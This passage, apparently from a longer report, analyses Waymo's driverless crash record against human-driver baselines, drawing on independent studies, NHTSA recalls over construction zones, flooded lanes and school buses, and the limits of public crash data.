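By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties. They exclude motorways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

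Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with any reported injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a reduction of 82%.

The table breaks down the injury crashes by type. Waymo shows confidence intervals only as bars on graphs, and not for every type, so the ranges below are calculated from the published counts. The calculation treats the human figure as exact and each Waymo crash as independent, so the ranges account for chance but not for faults in the comparison.

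| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
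| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Junction crashes fell by more than almost any other type for Waymo's cars, which suggests that dense interactions are not a serious weakness, since such a weakness should show at junctions. Head-on crashes are a possible exception. Waymo's cars had nine that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, and that difference could easily be chance.

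Some choices in the comparison favour Waymo. The company raises the injury crash figure for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo only with sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

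The human rate also explains most of the difference between cities in how much lower Waymo's crash rate was. Waymo's injury crash rate was similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles), but this was a 90% reduction from the human rate in San Francisco and a 65% reduction in Los Angeles, because the human rate Waymo used for San Francisco was nearly three times as high.

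### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied the first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, using the crash reports that operators have had to send to NHTSA since 2021. Many of these reports describe contact so slight that a human driver would have driven on, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, including uncertain cases, and compared them with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

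| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Difference from human rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | −68% | −75% to −60% |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | −61% | −74% to −41% |
| Waymo hit the vehicle in front | 2 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | −76% | −97% to +69% |
| Cyclist | 3 | +19% | −62% to +269% |

The study confirms that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, including in the side impacts typical of junctions. It includes only four crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, too few to confirm the reductions for those groups. Waymo's newer figures cover more than five times the distance and are better evidence on those groups, although the company produced them itself.

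The two analyses differ most in Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had, while Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above the human one, based on only two Waymo crashes. In San Francisco, where they had 25 Waymo crashes, they found a reduction of 35%, against Waymo's 90%. They counted crashes without injuries, and their human figures covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, without giving extra weight to the streets Waymo uses most. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends a good deal on which crashes researchers count and which human drivers they use for comparison.

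Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard. Twelve of them (29%) were side impacts, compared with 17% for Waymo. Cruise's planner may have been worse at junctions, but the difference could also be due to the small number of crashes or to location, since Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco while Waymo had large operations elsewhere. Without Cruise's mileage figures, we can't tell whether it had more side impacts per mile.

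### Turning across traffic

A vehicle turning across another's path, as in the left-turn example, is one of the few conflicts that researchers can identify in national crash data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven vehicles. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every operator. Jang used a language model to sort the operators' crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for police-reported crashes.

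The share of driverless crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was 23% to 46% of the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. Most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. Because Waymo's overall crash rate is also low, its rate of these turning crashes per mile is probably even further below the human rate.

The range understates the uncertainty in this result, because Jang could not measure how accurately the language model recognised this crash type. As a check, he counted every crash between vehicles in which either was turning left or making a U-turn. The driverless share was still lower in most comparisons, at 57% to 76% of the human share, but it exceeded the human share when he reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

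The data also don't show how many left turns the cars attempted. A planner that waits for a very large gap, or a navigation system that avoids awkward turns, would reduce these crashes without predicting any better what an oncoming driver will do.

Jang's other findings suggest that caution is part of the explanation. When two vehicles collided on crossing straight paths, the driverless car was already stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. Stopping when a conflict develops may prevent a worse crash or may leave the car in someone's way, and the crash type alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

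In simulation, BehaviorBench's rule-based planner mostly got stuck instead of colliding, so a robotaxi with the same weakness could have an excellent crash record.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Recall reports provide different information about the same fleet. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the company's report to NHTSA describes what went wrong.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles and describes 13 cases, on three days, in which a car entered a motorway construction zone. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The report attributes the failures to software that did not recognise the construction zone, or that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the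 motorway.

Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June and had updated every vehicle by the end of the month. The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the vehicle when it detects that the vehicle may be in one. But the problem came back, and in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed motorway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes that led to this recall.

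California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's motorways a few days earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department acted because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and a fourth had tried to pass a patrol car that was slowing the traffic behind it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

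An earlier recall, in May 2026, addressed the risk that a Waymo car on a faster road would detect a flooded lane it could not safely cross and slow down without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

Mistakes involving floods and closed lanes are mainly failures to understand the road, and a car could make them with no other traffic nearby. They are more like the debris and roadworks cases in Waymo's long-tail dataset than its merges and cut-ins. They can still involve other people, since a closed lane may have workers in it.

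Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day because they ran the same software. Human drivers judge separately, so when one misreads a set of cones, the next may still read them correctly.

### School buses

The school-bus failures come closer to the subject of interaction, because a prediction about another road user was part of the cause. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of Waymo's cars moved off too early:

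1. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles.
2. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other agents intended to do.
3. After that change, a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to clear the way, while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

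Each part of this behaviour would be reasonable in another situation. For example, a driver blocking a city bus should move. The error was in deciding who was waiting for whom, which is also the central question in the left turn.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. When NHTSA opened its investigation that October, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, it received about one citation every 1.2 million miles. Citations undercount violations because the police do not see every one. In later correspondence with Waymo, NHTSA referred to 19 documented passings in Austin alone.

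Waymo updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. It also reports that Austin's school district recorded five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, when every affected car had the update, but has not yet determined their cause. The update may have fixed only one of several ways in which the cars misjudge a stopped bus.

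### Crowds, police and other driverless cars

Clear examples of dense negotiation are harder to find in the public record. The police hand signals in the November recall are one example. When an officer waves traffic through a junction, the signals override the usual rules, and the driving system has to identify which gestures apply to its car while other drivers respond to the same officer. The patrol car slowing traffic on a California motorway is similar, since the driver behind has to understand that the officer wants everyone to stay back.

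On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. NHTSA describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. The scene was crowded, but the immediate danger came from a child whom the sensors may have been unable to detect. A careful driver might have expected children to run out there and slowed down in advance, so whether the car did this matters more than how hard it braked at the end.

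The most serious driverless case involved three parties. In 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged the victim. As in the left turn, one conflict led directly to another. Logs of ordinary driving are unlikely to contain anything like it, and a search for low time-to-collision between pairs of vehicles would not capture what made it so severe.

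Driverless cars also get in each other's way. Teoh and colleagues found two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars, in April and May 2023. Shared software evidently did not guarantee that the cars would coordinate. The federal data cover crashes, so it is unknown how often driverless cars block one another without touching.

The public learns about close calls mainly from videos. CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes clips that Waymo released in September 2026, in which one car stops for a pedestrian who runs out from behind a parked car and another avoids a cyclist who crosses on red at night. The clips show that the cars can handle some sudden encounters, but a company choosing its own clips has little reason to include those in which its car caused the problem.

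The rear-end crash figures give some indirect evidence about sudden braking. If Waymo's cars often braked for no good reason, the drivers behind should hit them more often than they hit human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that they hit Waymo's cars 40% less often, although the uncertainty range just includes no difference. In Waymo's newer data, front-to-rear crashes fell by less than any other type in the table. That is consistent with some unnecessary braking, but also with the fact that a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

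### How a low average can hide repeated failures

Suppose a fleet meets a particular kind of road closure once every million miles and gets it wrong every time, but only one mistake in 100 injures anybody. These mistakes would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's present rate is 0.67, so they would raise it by 1.5%, which is too little to notice, and the fleet would still have a very good crash record.

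The thirteen construction-zone entries fit this pattern. None involved an injury, so they do not raise an injury rate, however alarming they were. Waymo's comparison would not have included a crash there anyway, because it covers only surface streets and the entries happened on motorways.

The average also pools every software version that Waymo has used without a driver. A fault that appears with one release and lasts two months affects only a small part of the total distance. Miles driven on earlier versions cannot show how a new release will behave around a school bus.

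The recalls do not show that Waymo's cars are worse than people in these situations. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and misread road closures. A fair comparison would need to count how often each group met these situations and how often it failed. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the school-bus recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

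### What public data leave out

Operators must report crashes but not near misses, such as a car missing a pedestrian by 20 cm. Since June 2025, NHTSA has also set a minimum level of property damage for reporting, similar to the one for police reports. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but it removes many minor contacts from the records that might have given early warning of a problem.

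Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops across a lane and two other drivers collide while steering around it, that crash does not count. The human data leave out such crashes too, so the comparison is even-handed. But the omission matters more for situations with several road users, where one driver's mistake can cause a collision between two others.

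The record reflects remote workers' help as well as the planner's performance. A Waymo car in an unusual situation can request information about its surroundings from a remote worker, and the company expanded what those workers could do after the construction-zone entries. It does not say how many of its successful encounters involved this help. Teoh and colleagues add that the federal data do not distinguish remote advice from remote control of the car.

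Limits on where the cars drive have a similar effect. The cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo acknowledges that its cities have little snow. After the failures in April and May, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made changes. This was sensible, but it also stopped the fleet from collecting evidence where it had just done badly.

Empty cars make injury figures look better because nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the driverless Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had no occupants. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between the shares of driverless and human crashes that cause an injury. But empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's lower crash rate, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%.

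Finally, most of the detail comes from the operators, who write the crash descriptions and redact parts of them, sometimes the whole text. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, applied to the operators' descriptions, classified only seven of them the same way. Cruise did not fully report its 2023 pedestrian crash, which led to a consent order with NHTSA.

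To show how a fleet handles dense interactions, an operator would have to publish how often its cars encounter each kind of conflict and how often they brake hard, get stuck or request help in those conflicts. The operator's logs already contain most of this information, and the mining methods that researchers use to build datasets could extract much of it.
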